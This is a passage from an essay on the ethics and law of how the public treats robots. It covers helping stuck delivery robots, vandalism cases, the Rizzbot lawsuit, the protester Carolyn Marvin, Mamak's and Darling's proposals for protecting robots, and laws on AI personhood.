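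Dobrosovestnova also collected 194 posts from Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, many of them by people who described helping robots. But people may be more likely to post about helping than about walking past. She acknowledges that she could not take notes while watching without missing things, and that any count would partly have measured her own ability to notice. The five acts show that help was not extremely rare, but to estimate how likely people were to help, we would also need to know how often someone passed a stuck robot without helping. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites observations from a US city where some people helped stuck robots and others walked past them.

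Police in Tallinn have encouraged the public to help delivery robots. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* reports that officers found a robot stuck in the snow near a crossing. They wrote on Facebook that the robot, which had no face, was looking around "with a sad face" and that no pedestrian had helped it. It freed itself just as an officer got out to help, so the police stopped the traffic for it. They then told the public, "Let's be humane towards the robots, too, and help them cross the streets!" The post was light-hearted, but an appeal from the police can still make helping seem expected, even when the robot belongs to a private company.

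Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, tested whether seeing others help can change what people think they ought to do. They showed 210 people in the United States simulated videos of pedestrians and delivery robots sharing city streets in 2050. Each participant watched humans helping humans, humans helping robots, or robots helping humans. The helper warned of an approaching car, mentioned a closed road or picked up misplaced rubbish. Participants then imagined similar situations and rated their own obligation to help on a scale from −10 (prohibited) to 10 (required), with 0 meaning allowed and 5 encouraged.

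| What participants had watched | Obligation to help a robot | Obligation to help a human |
|---|---|---|
| Robots helping humans | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Humans helping robots | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| Humans helping humans | 1.58 | 4.49 |

People who had watched robots help humans felt almost as obliged to help a robot as to help a human. This suggests that they were thinking about reciprocity, or regarded helpful robots as part of a community in which everyone helps. If so, a company might get more help for its robots by making them useful to pedestrians than by making them look pitiful. But the average rating never reached "encouraged", let alone "required". People seem to have thought that helping a robot was good but that others could not demand it of them, and they thought much the same about these small favours for humans.

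The participants never had to help anyone. They had also just watched several examples of helping, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The ratings show that a few short videos can change what people say about a norm, but not that the change lasts.

Lindsay Ouellette, who studies robot abuse, goes further than most of these participants. In an interview with Temple University (2026), she lists not helping a stuck robot as a category of abuse, alongside kicking, hacking, graffiti, obstruction and filming for social media. This is hard to accept as a moral classification because it puts a woman who hurries past a robot in the snow in the same broad group as someone who kicks one over. Failing to help is wrong only if she had a duty to help, and calling it abuse assumes she did. The category may still be useful to researchers who want to record everything that can go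 badly for a robot.

### Is it unpaid work?

Critics in Tallinn objected that people who help delivery robots are working for the company without pay. Dobrosovestnova takes this objection seriously. Work does not always require a job contract, and it can be defined as activity that produces economic value. By this definition, someone who frees a stuck robot does a little work for the company, because she helps it complete a delivery it charges for. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) notes that service robots already rely on people the public rarely sees, including those who maintain and supervise them. Passers-by would add unpaid help to the work of these people, who are presumably paid.

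Freeing a stuck robot may take a passer-by very little effort, but a company that depends on such help could save a lot of money. Suppose, with invented figures, that passers-by free its robots 1,000 times in a winter and take ten seconds each time. They would spend less than three hours in total. If the company sent an employee for 20 minutes each time instead, it would pay for more than 330 hours of work.

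One reply is that helping a robot is ordinary courtesy, like holding a door open for a courier, which people don't think of as working for the courier's employer. Dobrosovestnova likewise suggests that helping a robot can be care as well as work, because people may be caring for others in their community through it. The customer gets her groceries, and the remote operator has one less problem. One online critic wondered whether a robot's request for help had really come from a low-wage worker.

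Helping a robot is most like helping a courier when a person benefits directly. Help can spare a courier with his hands full from putting down his parcels, but a robot in a snowdrift does not get cold or tired. Courtesy toward robots may also help a company replace couriers, some of whom share the same streets. Dobrosovestnova cites the vulnerability of human delivery workers as a reason for unease about directing so much empathy at the machines. These concerns make it reasonable to decline to push a robot out of the snow, though they do not make it wrong to help.

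Another reply is that helping keeps pavements clear. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* notes that delivery robots struggle with many of the same obstacles as people with mobility disabilities, and can become obstacles themselves. Moving a robot that blocks a wheelchair user helps that person, whether or not it also helps the company. But this reply justifies only getting the robot out of the way. It gives a passer-by no reason to help with the delivery if the robot is stuck on a verge where nobody needs to pass, or if she can move it aside without sending it on to its customer.

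Some people posting about the Tallinn robots thought helping them hindered their development, because engineers need to see where their machines fail. This is a weak reason to leave a robot stuck, since the company can record the problem even if someone solves it. Dobrosovestnova also found that Starship's developers wanted to make the robots less dependent on human help, so the company was not simply trying to get as much free labour as possible.

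The objection is stronger when designers plan to use the public's help. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) interprets the spontaneous help in Estonia as a sign that robots could make more use of passers-by, and *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes that robots ask for help playfully. A game may make the task more pleasant, but Dobrosovestnova argues that such nudges can disguise manipulation. A company that counts on people's help should at least make clear that it is asking for a favour. Passers-by have no reason to feel exploited when they help of their own accord, and a robot's polite request alone is no reason to feel guilty about walking on.

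### Attacks in the news

News reports cover attacks that researchers are unlikely to see. In late 2025, a group vandalised a driverless Waymo taxi in Los Angeles, shortly after one of the company's vehicles reportedly killed a shop cat in San Francisco. A driverless taxi is not a social robot, but the case shows that an attack can have a motive besides enjoyment. The same may be true of an older attack on a Knightscope security robot, which an animal shelter in San Francisco used to monitor homeless people. Popular Science reports that local residents knocked it over and smeared it with faeces. Other reports say people put a tarpaulin over it and barbecue sauce on its sensors. Homeless people accused the robot of harassing them, and the shelter withdrew it in December 2017.

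The attacker's motive matters when we judge what witnesses should have done. A witness has little reason to side with a man who kicks a grocery robot for a laugh. But if she sees a homeless man cover the sensors of a robot that is there to watch him, she may reasonably think the public should address his complaint before the damage. She can recognize that the shelter put the robot there without the consent of the people it watched and still disapprove of vandalism, or object if the attack endangered anyone.

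Delivery robots have also become targets, and Ouellette says that viral videos of people beating them up led to a new area of research. Such a video usually means that at least one other person was there to film it. The person filming may have been a friend of the attacker who joined in the abuse by recording it for fun, or a stranger who sensibly collected evidence to report it, and the video often does not show which. Viewers also cannot see people outside the frame who may have objected, called the company or decided that it was too dangerous to do either.

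News reports also can't show how common attacks or interventions are. Calculating a rate requires a count of all the encounters in which an attack could have happened, and uneventful deliveries rarely make the news. Attacks may also be more newsworthy when the robot is famous, as hitchBOT was, and less so once people are used to such attacks. Unusual kindness attracts attention too, which is how videos of robots in the Estonian snow spread in 2021. Delivery companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many trips their robots make, how often people damage or help them, and what others nearby do.

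## What the law requires of people who do not own the robot

The law protects robots from strangers mostly as property, like bicycles or shop windows. Someone who damages another person's robot may face a criminal charge, a claim for compensation or both. The law requires very little of people who see someone else damage a robot.

### Damage to property

Mamak writes in *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022) that destroying someone else's robot is already a property crime in Poland, and that kicking and damaging one in the street could be too. Intentionally damaging property is also a crime in the United States, as The Business Times notes in *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). Philadelphia police have warned that people who damage delivery robots may face charges for criminal damage or for breaking city rules (Infobae, *Bloquear robots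 que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel*, 2026).

These offences protect the owner, so someone who smashes their own robot normally commits none of them. They may still break another law if they endanger people, leave debris in the road or make a false insurance claim.

Prosecutors sometimes charge people who attack robots with offenses that do not depend on damage to the robot. In 2017, a drunk man tipped over a 135-kilogram Knightscope K5 security robot outside its maker's headquarters in California. The robot sent an alert and sounded a siren, and two employees detained him. NZ Herald's *Man arrested for 'assaulting' robot* reports that he faced charges of prowling and public intoxication.

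The loss can also fall on the public. In Hollister, California, a man knocked over a robot that was checking the accessibility of pavements for the city, and another man struck two robots and poured what police believe was beer on one. Police later identified two suspects, both of whom they had arrested on other grounds, according to CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks*. Each robot could cover six or seven miles a day, compared with two or three for a two-person crew. Residents who needed better pavements therefore had a stake in the robots' safety, even though a company owned them.

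Few people are arrested for attacking delivery robots. A Philadelphia police spokesperson said that officers will not know about an attack unless someone reports it. But the head of Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots in several US cities, said that his company very rarely calls the police and does not want to use their resources for this. If the owner thinks a kick is not worth an officer's time, a witness has little reason to call the police on the owner's behalf, though she can still tell the company.

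### The Rizzbot lawsuit

During a livestream in September 2025, the influencer Darren Jason Watkins Jr., known as IShowSpeed, punched a humanoid robot called Rizzbot and put it in a headlock. According to the complaint, as GDN Online reports it, the robot had insulted him and made an obscene gesture. The company behind it, Social Robotics, sued him in Texas late that year. IBTimes UK's *iShowSpeed Rizzbot Scandal Explained* reports that the company is asking for $1 million and that the suit also names Mixed Management and Ames Ward.

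Joel Levine, the company's lawyer, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed* that the robot was a total loss and that the company had missed valuable opportunities, including appearances with the YouTuber MrBeast and on a football programme. NDTV's *YouTuber IShowSpeed Sued For Allegedly Causing "Significant Damages" To Viral Humanoid Rizzbot* adds that the company complains of a significant fall in viewers. According to Rizzbot's website, each robot costs more than $15,000 to build. If replacing it costs about that much, the physical damage is only about 1.5% of the claim.

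Rizzbot's relationship with its audience matters a great deal in this lawsuit, but only as a company asset. If Watkins had attacked an identical but unknown robot in the same way, the claim would presumably have been much smaller.

The complaint says that Watkins "intentionally assaulted" the robot, which makes the robot sound like a human victim. But according to GDN Online, it also says that he acted without the owner's "implied consent". An owner's consent would ordinarily defeat a claim for damage to his property, but it would not excuse a stranger who beat the owner's dog.

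These are allegations, and the early reports do not include a court ruling. Levine said that Rizzbot was working again, which is hard to reconcile with a total loss unless the company rebuilt or replaced it. Austin police told FOX 7 Austin that their investigation was still open.

### Blocking a delivery robot

Someone can interfere with a robot without touching it. Since delivery robots arrived in Philadelphia in March 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, has stood in front of them to protest companies replacing human delivery workers. In October, police asked her to step aside and arrested her when she repeatedly refused. They cited her for disorderly conduct, according to *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (Hunt, 2026). She plans to keep blocking robots and to contest the charge, arguing that the First Amendment protects her right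 to protest.

Marvin told CNN, "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did." She then learned that a Pennsylvania law, Act 106 of 2020, classes delivery robots as pedestrians under the state's traffic code, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. Drivers must yield to the robots at crosswalks, but the robots must give way to pedestrians and cyclists. Operators who break the rules can face fines of $25 to $1,000, Infobae reports.

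A robot that the law classes as a "pedestrian" does not have a pedestrian's claims on other people. The law needs rules for drivers when a robot crosses the road, and putting the robot in an existing category provides them without implying that anyone can wrong it. On the pavement, the robot has to yield to Marvin. She was arrested after she refused to obey the police, so her arrest does not show that people must move out of a robot's way.

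Marvin says she usually delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes and never blocks human pedestrians. This inconveniences the company and a customer whose lunch is late. Whether her protest is fair to them depends on how people may oppose a business in public, and we would ask much the same question if she stood in front of an unoccupied delivery van.

### Darling's and Mamak's proposals

Property law lets the man in case B beat his own companion robot. Darling and Mamak have each proposed protections that might restrict him.

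Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, explores whether people's tendency to project emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for robotic companions, like the protection animals have under abuse laws. Such laws can bind owners as well as strangers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, she notes that people already interact differently with robots designed to engage them socially, though she admits that giving a robot a different legal status from a toaster seems far-fetched. Her main reason for protecting these robots is that the way people treat them could carry over to people and animals.

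The law blog barnoldlaw (2012) notes that to protect social robots, legislators would have to define "social robot", "mistreatment" and even "death" while the technology kept changing. It suggests borrowing from animal abuse laws, but that would settle only some cases. A vet can examine a dog for injuries and signs of pain. If a robot's owner wipes its memory, a user who was attached to it might feel that it had died, but its body is unharmed and a court could not decide the case by asking how much it suffered.

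Mamak proposes a narrower ban that avoids the question of moral status. His draft reads: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." The punishment would be a reprimand or a fine, with no prison sentence or criminal record. The ban would cover only intentional violence and would exempt artistic performances. People could do as they liked with their own robots at home.

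His argument runs as follows:

1. Polish law already forbids some acts in public, such as swearing, nudity and drinking alcohol, because they make witnesses uncomfortable, although people may do them in private.
2. Many people find violence against life-like robots unpleasant to watch and consider it immoral.
3. A consistent legal system should therefore forbid such violence in public too.

Mamak uses "life-like" because a passer-by can see whether a robot looks like a person or an animal, but often cannot tell what social role it has. Oddly, this test would protect a companion robot in case B if the robot looked like a person or an animal, but probably not the faceless delivery robot in case A. Serve's delivery robots have bright white circles for eyes and human names on their sides, so a court might have to decide whether the eyes make them life-like.

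The second premise is the most doubtful. Mamak quotes a Polish Supreme Court ruling that defines an indecent act as one that causes "widespread" negative judgements and feelings such as disgust and anger. He cites Twitter users who condemned the destruction of hitchBOT, and a survey in which people mostly opposed rights for robots but favoured protecting them from cruelty. But people who post about a destroyed robot are likely to be those who care about it, and Mamak calls for more research before any legal decision.

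He also considers whether the public should instead learn that robots cannot suffer. He replies that people's empathy does not depend on such beliefs, and cites a study in which people assigned punishment and responsibility to automated agents without crediting them with mental states. That study is about blaming machines, so it is weak evidence that people who understood how a robot worked would still be upset to see someone beat it. Even if they were, a liberal society tolerates many things that some people dislike seeing, as Sweeney argues.

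Neither proposal would oblige a witness to step in. Witnesses are the people Mamak's ban would protect. If the man in case B told a witness to mind her own business, the ban would let her answer that he was breaking the law.

### Duties to rescue and report

Laws that require strangers to help are unusual even when the victim is human. Most US states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger, though Vermont requires people to help someone in grave physical danger. Poland punishes failing to aid a person in grave danger with up to three years in prison, but Mamak explains that the offence does not apply when an animal is dying or a valuable artwork is about to burn, so it does not cover robots either. Giving robots the same legal protection as animals would therefore not create a duty to rescue them, at least in Poland.

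In criminal law, a person's beliefs can matter as well as the facts. Mamak writes that under Polish law, someone who mistakes a robot for a human and attacks it could be guilty of attempting to attack a human being. The same law does not punish a witness who fails to help because she doesn't realise anyone is in danger.

Reporting laws require less of people than rescue laws, since making a phone call is usually safe. The US laws that Darling cites to support her moral argument mostly require professionals to report suspected abuse. A few states go further. Texas, for example, requires anyone with reason to believe that a child is being abused to report it. Two justifications are that children often cannot report abuse themselves and that they may suffer serious harm if nobody does.

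These justifications apply poorly to robots. Many delivery robots have cameras and remote supervisors, one of the Hollister robots recorded the man who then struck it, and the K5 called for help itself. A stronger reason for a reporting law would be that robot abuse is a sign of danger to children or animals, but researchers have not shown that it is. Until they do, punishing people for not reporting a kicked robot would be hard to justify.

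### Electronic persons and laws against AI personhood

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". The status was meant to make these robots responsible for repairing damage they caused, not to protect them from people. Even if the Commission had adopted the idea, it would not necessarily have changed what a pedestrian owed a robot.

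The proposal was controversial and never became law. In a 2020 resolution on liability for AI, the Parliament itself said it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality.

Gunkel and colleagues describe several responses from legal scholars. Avila Negri thinks proposals like the Parliament's borrow from company law without considering how a robot's body makes it different from a company. Bertolini and Episcopo want lawyers to decide for each kind of machine whether legal standing would serve a practical purpose. Mocanu would replace the choice between person and thing with a range of legal statuses. Under any of these approaches, a robot could, like a company, have some legal powers or responsibilities without being able to suffer.

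In the US, by contrast, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, also proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient. A legal declaration either way could set how courts treat a machine, but it could not change whether the machine can feel.

Denying AI personhood also doesn't rule out protecting it from cruelty. Idaho's law denies personhood to animals as well as AI, yet torturing a dog is still a crime there. In a survey that Gunkel and colleagues describe, only about a third of US adults were likely to endorse personhood and legal standing for AI, even if it were sentient. Some of the others may still have thought that a sentient machine deserved protection from cruelty, as most people think dogs do.

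### Law and moral duty

A legal duty is not always evidence of an independent moral one. Mamak points out that ships have had formal legal status because it was useful, though nobody thinks a ship can suffer. The law also allows many things people should not do, such as humiliating a friend. The lack of a legal duty to help robots therefore does not show that helping them is morally optional. But the reasons for leaving that duty out of the law, such as that there is no victim, may also count against a moral duty.

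Law can change what people owe each other. Once Pennsylvania required drivers to yield to robots at crosswalks, robot operators could plan routes expecting drivers to yield, and a driver who didn't might cause a crash. Law can also change people's moral opinions. Mamak mentions the recognition that marital rape should be a crime, and suggests that banning public violence against robots might lead people to see robots as morally significant.

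He accepts that opponents of moral status for robots could reject his ban because of this effect. Their worry seems reasonable. A law that exists to spare witnesses discomfort could lead the witnesses' children to believe that robots feel pain, and they might later use that belief to argue for stronger protection. Legislators could reduce the risk by stating in the law that its purpose is to protect the public.

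### Collective measures without robot rights

The public could do much about robot abuse without deciding whether robots have rights. Schools and parents can teach children not to torment a robot for the same reasons they teach them not to break things or frighten people. Standards could require a visible contact number on every delivery robot, so that a passer-by can report a problem without working out who owns the robot.

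Designers could also change how robots react. Garcia Goo and colleagues argue that robots in social settings need to recognise abuse and respond to it. They worry that a poor response may reinforce violence against people of the gender the robot embodies. That would be a reason for a design standard even if nobody could wrong a robot.

Cities can also decide where robots may go. The Business Times reports that voters in one Chicago ward overwhelmingly opposed letting them onto more streets, and that the mayor of Glendale, California, has proposed a pause. In 2025, the Los Angeles City Council asked its transport department to study how the robots affect pedestrians and accessibility. These measures give people who object to the robots an alternative to attacking them. They may also prevent more attacks than a new offence would, if residents are attacking robots partly because companies introduced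 them without asking.

An informal norm may be enough for robots that the public has some reason to accept. The city of Hollister told residents they were welcome to take selfies with its survey robots but asked them to "give it space to work just like you would for City crews". People step around a road crew because the work benefits the town, and they can do the same for a robot without believing it minds being interrupted.
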